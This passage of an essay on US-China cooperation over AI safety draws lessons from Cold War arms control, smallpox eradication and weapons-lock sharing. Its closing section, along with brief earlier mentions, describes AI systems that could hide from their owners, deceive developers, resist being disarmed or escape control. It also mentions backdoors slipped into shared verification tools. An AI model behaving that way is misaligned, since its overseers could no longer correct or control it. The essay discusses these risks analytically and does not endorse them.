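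Commercial interests explain some of these divisions. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the five scholars who applied Sunstein's idea to AI, told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies. He worried that people were using the need to stay ahead of China to justify going faster than they should. Gabbott recalls that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, warned senators that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A company with a product to sell would have reason to argue this whether or not it was true.

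Chinese views on runaway AI also differ. In March 2024, Chinese scientists and a former vice minister signed the IDAIS red lines, including the one on self-replication. Two months later, Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic concern. They had grown up in the same country as the signatories, but their job was to get the export controls lifted.

The officials may also have believed what they said. Sullivan thinks Beijing found the danger abstract because it cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about building a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Remler is less sure. He points out that leading Chinese laboratories complain openly about lacking the computing power to compete at the frontier, which suggests that they want to compete there.

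These cases show that people from one culture can reach opposite conclusions about AI when they have different jobs, interests or evidence. But disagreement within a country does not prove that countries are alike. Norwegians and Indonesians both vary in height, but Norwegians are still taller on average.

### Who would lose access

Many developing countries instead object that safety rules might keep them from using the best AI. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build up their use of AI. That September, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. States that had no part in writing such rules have good reason to question whose interests the rules serve.

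Xi has taken up this complaint. In Shanghai in July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. China has an interest in this because its companies publish many of the open models that developing countries would use, but the complaint may still be justified.

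The November chip rule gives an idea of what losing access could look like. Companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand must now apply for American licences to buy advanced chips, because the US government thinks chips sold to these countries are unusually likely to be passed on to China. The rule is about rivalry with China rather than safety, but a safety agreement that limited chips could have the same effect. A Malaysian hospital that wanted to run a diagnostic model on its own machines might wait months for a licence because smugglers had used a warehouse in the same city.

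Most Brazilians are Christian, most Indonesians are Muslim and most Thais are Buddhist. Washington singled out these countries for their place in the chip trade, not their culture. They object to who bears the burden of a rule and who decides it. These are questions of justice, but people from very different traditions can raise the same objections, and negotiators can partly meet them. For example, negotiators could combine a limit on open models with guaranteed access to tested models at a low price. A hospital using those models would still depend on a foreign supplier, whose government might one day cut off access.

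### When political values are part of culture

These tests treat culture and politics as separate, but some political values are also cultural. Suppose Beijing promises to make its companies test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge. American officials would trust the promise more if Chinese journalists, courts or independent auditors could expose a company that cheated. The Communist Party restricts all three because it regards control of information as essential to its rule, so Beijing's promises are hard to check partly because of the Party's values.

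American political values create a different obstacle. Americans want courts and elections to limit the president's power, so a company can challenge a president's order in court and the next president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI. Even a Chinese official who fully trusted an American negotiator could doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election.

Views about government may have contributed to the misunderstanding in Geneva. Karman Lucero, a scholar of Chinese law, argued in Project Syndicate in August 2024 that the US approach to dialogue follows from its system of government. Federal officials concentrate on concrete risks that they can manage or regulate directly, and they sent people who work on those risks. If Lucero is right, both delegations were doing what their governments usually do.

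Older cultural differences seem less important. Gabbott cites the researcher Sarah Bosscha, who says European and Chinese thinking differ most over the Confucian value of harmony, which puts a person's duties to the community before individual claims. But the philosopher Joseph Chan argues that Confucianism can support human rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also mentions duties to the community.

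Taiwan and Japan provide a rough test of whether the obstacles are cultural or political. Taiwan shares a language and a Confucian heritage with mainland China, but the two governments are bitter rivals. Japan's traditions differ greatly from America's, but the two countries are close allies. Shared heritage is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. However, Taiwan and the mainland also differ in their political values, so the comparison supports the idea that political values matter. Those values can change. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and within a decade was electing its president.

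The view that the obstacles are mainly political is mostly right about inherited ethics, but less convincing about secrecy and state power. A government that values secrecy will find it harder to accept inspectors, even when it has nothing to hide about AI.

### What rivals can share at low risk

Rivals who cannot trust each other may still be able to work together on some technical problems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which ones. They consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

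- It might make AI everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival to catch up or get ahead.
- It might reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas of work. The table gives an example of each area and some of their main concerns.

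| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a backdoor lets a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state steers the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A rival uses the computers for harmful work |
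| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | The methods help a rival to improve its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. A verification method can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution. To guard against backdoors in the verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Protocols reveal little because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

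Evaluations are riskier because examiners try to draw out the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". A technique like that improves a test, but a rival can also use it to get more out of its own model.

Even if governments agree more readily on the need to prevent a cyberattack than on what counts as bias, their experts may find it easier to work together on bias, which is a problem for the common-ground argument. The evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest to share include tests for false or biased content, which are closer to AI ethics. Tests of hacking ability reveal much more sensitive information.

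Bucknall and colleagues rely on judgment instead of measurements. They do not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, which may be why Singer, one of the group, wants the two governments to begin with testing, one of the harder areas. He would let them discuss how to organize red-teaming, but not specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data. Bessent has also promised to exchange good practice on testing. Both seem to think the benefits are worth some risk.

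RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical matters altogether may be safer. It points out that the same training method can make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which help companies that are short of chips. Even a pure safety improvement could do harm, because a government with more reliable AI might give it more dangerous work. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but RAND argues that a lead of a few months could still matter.

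RAND would therefore start with subjects such as red lines, risk management and how to run a safety institute. The United States could learn from China on some of these. When RAND was writing, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required companies to report some incidents, while Americans were still discussing how such a system might work.

### Making AI safe in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that each country make its own AI safe for its own reasons, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". The two governments would exchange warnings and testing methods, and treat binding agreements as a bonus.

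The proposal can work without trust. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes the danger of engineered viruses very seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe it. But they can ask how Chinese laboratories test for that danger. A detailed answer shows that somebody has done the work, while a vague one suggests that nobody has. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it.

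Like Singer, he rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls and Beijing would promise to do more about safety. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it sees safety as a concession to someone else. This argument is good for research but weaker for promises that outsiders can check. For example, a company required to screen orders for synthetic DNA would still screen them even if its government had agreed to the requirement only to get chips.

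Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. In the two-state example, each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and the United States would lose 30 points by being left behind. Suppose that "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk of catastrophe, and that making Chinese AI 2 per cent more capable would lose the United States 2 per cent of those 30 points, or 0.6 points. If Chinese AI has an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the technique reduces this to 6 per cent and saves the United States 2 points, so sharing is worthwhile. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the technique saves half a point, and an American official would do better to keep it secret. Officials who agree about values could therefore disagree about sharing because they disagree about the risk.

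The proposal works best against dangers that each country has reason to reduce by itself, such as chatbots that help terrorists. It does less to address a race between them to develop AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to use the September dialogue to start discussing how to slow the pace of AI development. Neither is likely to slow down much unless it expects the other to do the same, so a slowdown would require the promises that Sheehan thinks are probably unattainable for now. He hopes that better information will at least stop each side from assuming the worst. Such information should help if each is being more careful than the other believes. But if American officials learn that a Chinese laboratory has skipped its safety tests to save three months, they may decide that their own companies cannot spend three months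 on tests either.

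## What the Cold War shows about cooperation between enemies

American and Soviet leaders also had to decide how careful to be while guessing how careful the other side was. During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, each government built thousands of nuclear weapons and hoped that the other's political system would disappear. They still signed agreements on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and germ warfare, and they worked together to wipe out smallpox.

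People who argue that states can cooperate to avoid AI catastrophe despite disagreeing on AI ethics often cite the Cold War, because the two sides cooperated without ever settling their dispute over communism. Some of the cases support this argument well, but the first serious attempt at an agreement failed, and the Soviet Union secretly violated a later one for well over a decade.

### The Baruch Plan

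In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that the United States eventually give up its atomic bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the experts who drafted the plan. They thought inspections alone could not stop cheating, because the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb. So they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

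President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). But he had changed the plan. The original relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, whereas Baruch wanted swift punishment that no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first and the United States to give up its bombs only at the end. This order would have let the Americans learn what resources the Soviets had and then withdraw with their bombs intact.

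Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered terms that just as plainly favoured his own side. All states would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, when only the United States had any, and each state would punish its own offenders. In December ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then, in Zaidi and Dafoe's view, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

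Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Even if both governments had wanted an agreement, they would have had trouble verifying it. Inspectors who were free to search the Soviet Union for a hidden bomb factory would also have found targets for American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied Washington without seeming like a mortal threat to Moscow. Inspecting AI laboratories could pose the same problem, because an inspector who sees enough of a company's computers to rule out a secret model may also learn how to copy or sabotage its other models.

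The American and Soviet governments hardly argued about the ethics of atomic energy, so the failure mostly supports the view that politics is the main obstacle. Values played some part, since a government that depended on secrecy had more to fear from inspectors. But this was a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than narrower measures. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, similarly takes the plan's failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Later agreements fit both conclusions, because none required either superpower to hand its weapons to anyone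 else.

### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. Their messages to each other took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle and hoping he would ride straight to the telegraph office.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Operators sent regular test messages. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

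The US-Soviet hotline is the closest precedent for the new US-China incident channel, but it didn't require either side to give up weapons or accept inspections. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

In August 1963, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nuclear tests had spread radioactive dust around the world, and governments had spent years discussing a ban on all of them. But a small underground explosion could look much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, so American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and Soviet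 leaders would allow no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests and covered only those that each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

The three governments kept the treaty almost completely, although some underground tests leaked radiation. But the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty protected people from fallout without doing much to slow the arms race, which fits the explanation that governments agree when they have to give up little. The treaty also shows that negotiators can save part of an agreement by dropping what they can't check.

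The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. International inspectors check that countries without weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them.

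In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since some countries relied on an ally's weapons and might not have built their own even without it. The treaty has also had failures. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

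The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) warns that the risk of more countries pursuing nuclear weapons is rising while the tools for managing it are weakening. It also cites worsening relations between the major nuclear powers and the approaching end of the last American-Russian treaty on strategic weapons. Even a successful agreement can weaken over time, so the Cold War record does not guarantee that rivals who agree on AI will keep agreeing.

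The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because the superpowers were mostly restraining others. It is less attractive as a model of fairness, since many countries complain that the nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm. Countries that fear losing access to frontier AI could expect similar treatment.

### Smallpox as a common enemy and as a secret weapon

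In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, which killed about three in ten people who caught it. From 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led an intensified campaign. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and many specialists. When health workers found a case, they isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. International commissions accepted a country as free of smallpox only after at least two years without a case. The last person to catch the disease naturally was a Somali hospital cook, in 1977.

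The campaign to eradicate smallpox is a strong example of enemies cooperating against a shared danger. Neither superpower gave up a military advantage by vaccinating villagers in India, and both would save money once they could stop vaccinating their own citizens. During the same years, however, Soviet military scientists were turning the smallpox virus into a weapon.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before states agreed to ban them in the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers worried that germ weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were in charge of the convention's official papers. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council,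 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up an organization called Biopreparat, which seemed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat.

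Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited it. Another defector, Ken Alibek, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

This case damages the common-ground argument more than the Baruch Plan does. Soviet leaders didn't need to settle any dispute about ethics before they signed, and they publicly agreed that these weapons were abhorrent. The separability and comparative claims were true of the convention, and the Soviet Union broke it anyway. Its leaders also knew that viruses cross borders, since they were helping to eradicate one. Self-interest should make every government fear an engineered epidemic, but it did not stop the Soviet government from preparing to cause one.

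Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that the Soviet government still shared an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists and small countries. The convention also survived, and the United States did not go back to making germ weapons, because Nixon had concluded that his country was better off without them whatever Moscow did. Relying on a promise that is worth keeping only if the rival keeps it too would be much more dangerous.

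Diplomats later spent years drafting rules for inspections under the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

| Case | How each side could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Regular test messages | Leaders used it in later crises |
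| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Instruments outside the other's territory | The parties largely complied and moved their tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors | Most members complied, Iraq cheated and North Korea left |
| Smallpox campaign, 1967–80 | International teams looked for cases | The disease disappeared |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
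| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Both sides mostly complied until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

The last treaty in the table limited missile defences. The Soviet Union broke it in the 1980s by building a large radar station where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted the station, though they could not have photographed what was growing in Biopreparat's laboratories. Soviet officials eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the station down.

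### How experts' ideas reached governments

When American officials proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant and argued that defence was moral and attack was not. American strategists worried that if one side could block most of the other's missiles, it might be tempted to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy, expecting this, would build more missiles or strike even earlier. Five years later the Soviet government signed a treaty based on the American reasoning.

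In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits the change largely to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy they want to promote. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied heavily on experts' theories about what one would be like. One of these experts, Jerome Wiesner, had worked on a government study of civil defence in 1957 and concluded that no feasible defence could protect the American people from a nuclear war. The US government adopted the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

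Adler describes the experts as several factions united mainly by their opposition to the same intellectual and political rivals, much as Sunstein would expect. They were also a national group that first had to persuade its own government. If Adler is right, scientists who want a US-China agreement on AI may achieve more by winning arguments at home than by collecting foreign signatures.

Another explanation for the treaty is that Soviet leaders may have realised they would lose a race to build missile defences after the US Senate narrowly approved a new system in 1969. They would then have had a reason to want a limit even if the theory had not persuaded them. The Soviet change of mind fits both explanations, and both may be partly right, since the theory explained why the leading side would also accept a limit.

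Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* gives more weight to networks that crossed the Iron Curtain. The best known is Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested putting sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. The proposal clearly reached the Soviet leadership, because three months later Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many visits inspectors could make.

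In Evangelista's account, the Soviet system made such influence rare but powerful. Few people could reach the leader, but if he liked an idea, he could act on it without persuading a parliament. This would be encouraging for scientists with contacts in Beijing, where power is also highly centralized, but a leader with that much freedom can also easily abandon a policy.

Many observers think these activists had negligible influence and that President Reagan's policies ended the Cold War. A Physics Today review of the book *Unarmed Forces* notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". The activists' influence is hard to judge because leaders choose whom they listen to. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, wanted to cut military spending and may have welcomed scientists who gave him good arguments for it.

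Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a more modest claim for Pugwash, telling Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists kept sharing their views even when their governments seemed very far from trusting each other. This seems right, and it may be the best reason for holding meetings like IDAIS, because governments that suddenly want to negotiate will need people who already understand each other's terms. But such networks do not guarantee success. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, traces some of the spirit of that cooperation to scientists and strategists, but many of the cooperative programmes eventually faltered.

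The Soviet germ programme is a warning against relying on scientists' goodwill. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an eminent Soviet biochemist, helped persuade the leadership to expand it. Friendly experts can also be honestly wrong about a secret programme. In the 1980s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet claim that infected meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk plausible. He later led the team that disproved it by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military plant.

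### When rivals share safety devices

In the early 1960s, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it.

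The United States was less generous later. In the 1990s it turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks. After the attacks of September 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons with equipment such as night-vision goggles and helicopters, but it did not share the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device might contain a secret off switch.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that whether rivals manage to share weapon safety technology depends partly on how complex it is. An official can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech. But modern locks are built deep into the weapon, so engineers can't help a rival install one without discussing how the weapon works. Those discussions require long contact and trust between the two countries' specialists, and they could reveal secrets. Two governments may therefore fail to share the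 technology even when both want safer weapons.

If Ding is right, rivals should find it easiest to share AI safety ideas that are simple to state, such as requiring a person's approval before an AI agent can reach the internet. A method for training a model not to deceive its developers would be harder to share if it worked only for engineers who knew how the model was built. The hardest safety problems may need methods that depend on this kind of knowledge.

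### Ideology and fear

The superpowers signed arms control treaties while they were still enemies. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, but the treaty still came into force in 1970. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later he was in Moscow to sign the treaty on missile defences.

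In 1956, however, Khrushchev declared that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. He still expected communism to win, but he now thought it could do so without a war, which made limiting the weapons more sensible. Mao, who distrusted this change, denounced the test ban as a fraud. He also had a practical reason to object, because China had not yet tested its first bomb. American and Chinese leaders probably do not need to agree about democracy to cooperate on AI, but cooperation would be hard if either believed that war between them was inevitable.

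Several of the agreements followed frightening crises. The hotline and the test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet intelligence officers, and Reagan was shaken to learn that Soviet leaders might really fear an American attack. Four years later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that required both countries to destroy their medium-range missiles and admit each other's inspectors. In the two-state example, a crisis can raise both governments' estimates of the danger at once, perhaps into the range where each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

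But fear can also push governments to build more weapons. Hiroshima made Stalin speed up his bomb project. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing and exploded the largest bomb in history. And the United States and the Soviet Union didn't need a crisis to work together on eradicating smallpox. With so few cases, we can say only that crises sometimes help enemies cooperate.

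*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted at the Vatican in July, urges governments not to wait for a crisis before acting. The laureates write that the world missed a chance to avoid permanent nuclear fear, and that AI now presents a similar danger. They want a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and a ban on fully automated self-improvement by AI systems that nobody can monitor and halt. Their warning is sound, since people survived the Cuban missile crisis partly by luck. But the Cold War offers few examples of rivals slowing down before they were frightened.

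### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so a president who agreed to stop testing them could simply give the order. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and they have investors, rivals and lawyers. This makes agreements harder to carry out, but governments can regulate companies. When diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemical companies helped design inspections that protected their trade secrets. The larger difficulty may be that a government could break a promise without knowing it if a company does not tell officials what its newest model can do.

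The ease of copying AI models weakens the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty much more. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and to hide, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like. The usual reply is that somebody has to train the model first, which takes thousands of scarce chips that governments can track.

That reply works well for the newest models but gets weaker as they age. Suppose a dangerous model costs $300 million to train this year, and better methods cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds every year. Matching it would cost $100 million after one year and less than $4 million after four. Controls on chips would then delay the spread of the dangerous ability but not prevent it. Still, a four-year delay could be very valuable if defenders used it to repair software and stockpile vaccines.

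Verification is an even more serious problem. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but outsiders can tell little about what a data centre's computers are doing. In this respect, AI is closer to biology than to nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying precedent. The best response is to start with what outsiders can observe, such as large data centres and chip shipments, as the negotiators of 1963 started with tests above ground. Research can then expand what outsiders can detect. Better seismology made underground tests much easier to detect, although a treaty banning all tests, opened for signature in 1996, has still not come into force.

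Governments may also get round a limit that covers only what is easiest to count. In 1972 the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the superpowers' numbers of missile launchers, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on computing power might similarly lead companies to train more capable models with the same number of chips. ControlAI cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival, but admits that the talks did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals.

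AI also has much greater commercial value than atomic energy had in the 1940s, when people hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines but nobody was making much money from it. AI is already a large business. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, and that they see no such point for AI. In the two-state example, both differences make a lead more valuable and so increase the temptation to race.

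This is a strong argument against expecting a general halt to AI development, but it matters less for narrow rules, since a chatbot that refuses to help with nerve agents can still be profitable. Commercial interests can even favour safety, because one company's disaster can ruin a whole industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, nuclear power companies from East and West founded an association to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from accidents. It first met in Moscow in 1989, before the Cold War was over.

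The last difference is that an AI system might itself become the danger. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it cannot hide from its owners or resist being disarmed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the risk of accidents is probably harder to manage with AI, and that officials may find it harder to believe in. Cold War officials had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas runaway AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Governments also deterred each other by threatening to retaliate, which would not work on an AI system that had nothing they could threaten.

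An AI system that nobody controls would threaten both sides, as smallpox did. Gorbachev recalled that at their first summit, in 1985, Reagan asked him whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same in return. Unlike an alien attack, however, the danger from AI would come from systems built in the hope of getting ahead of a rival. Until a powerful AI system escapes control, the government of the country developing it may see it as an advantage, as Soviet leaders saw the smallpox virus in their laboratories.
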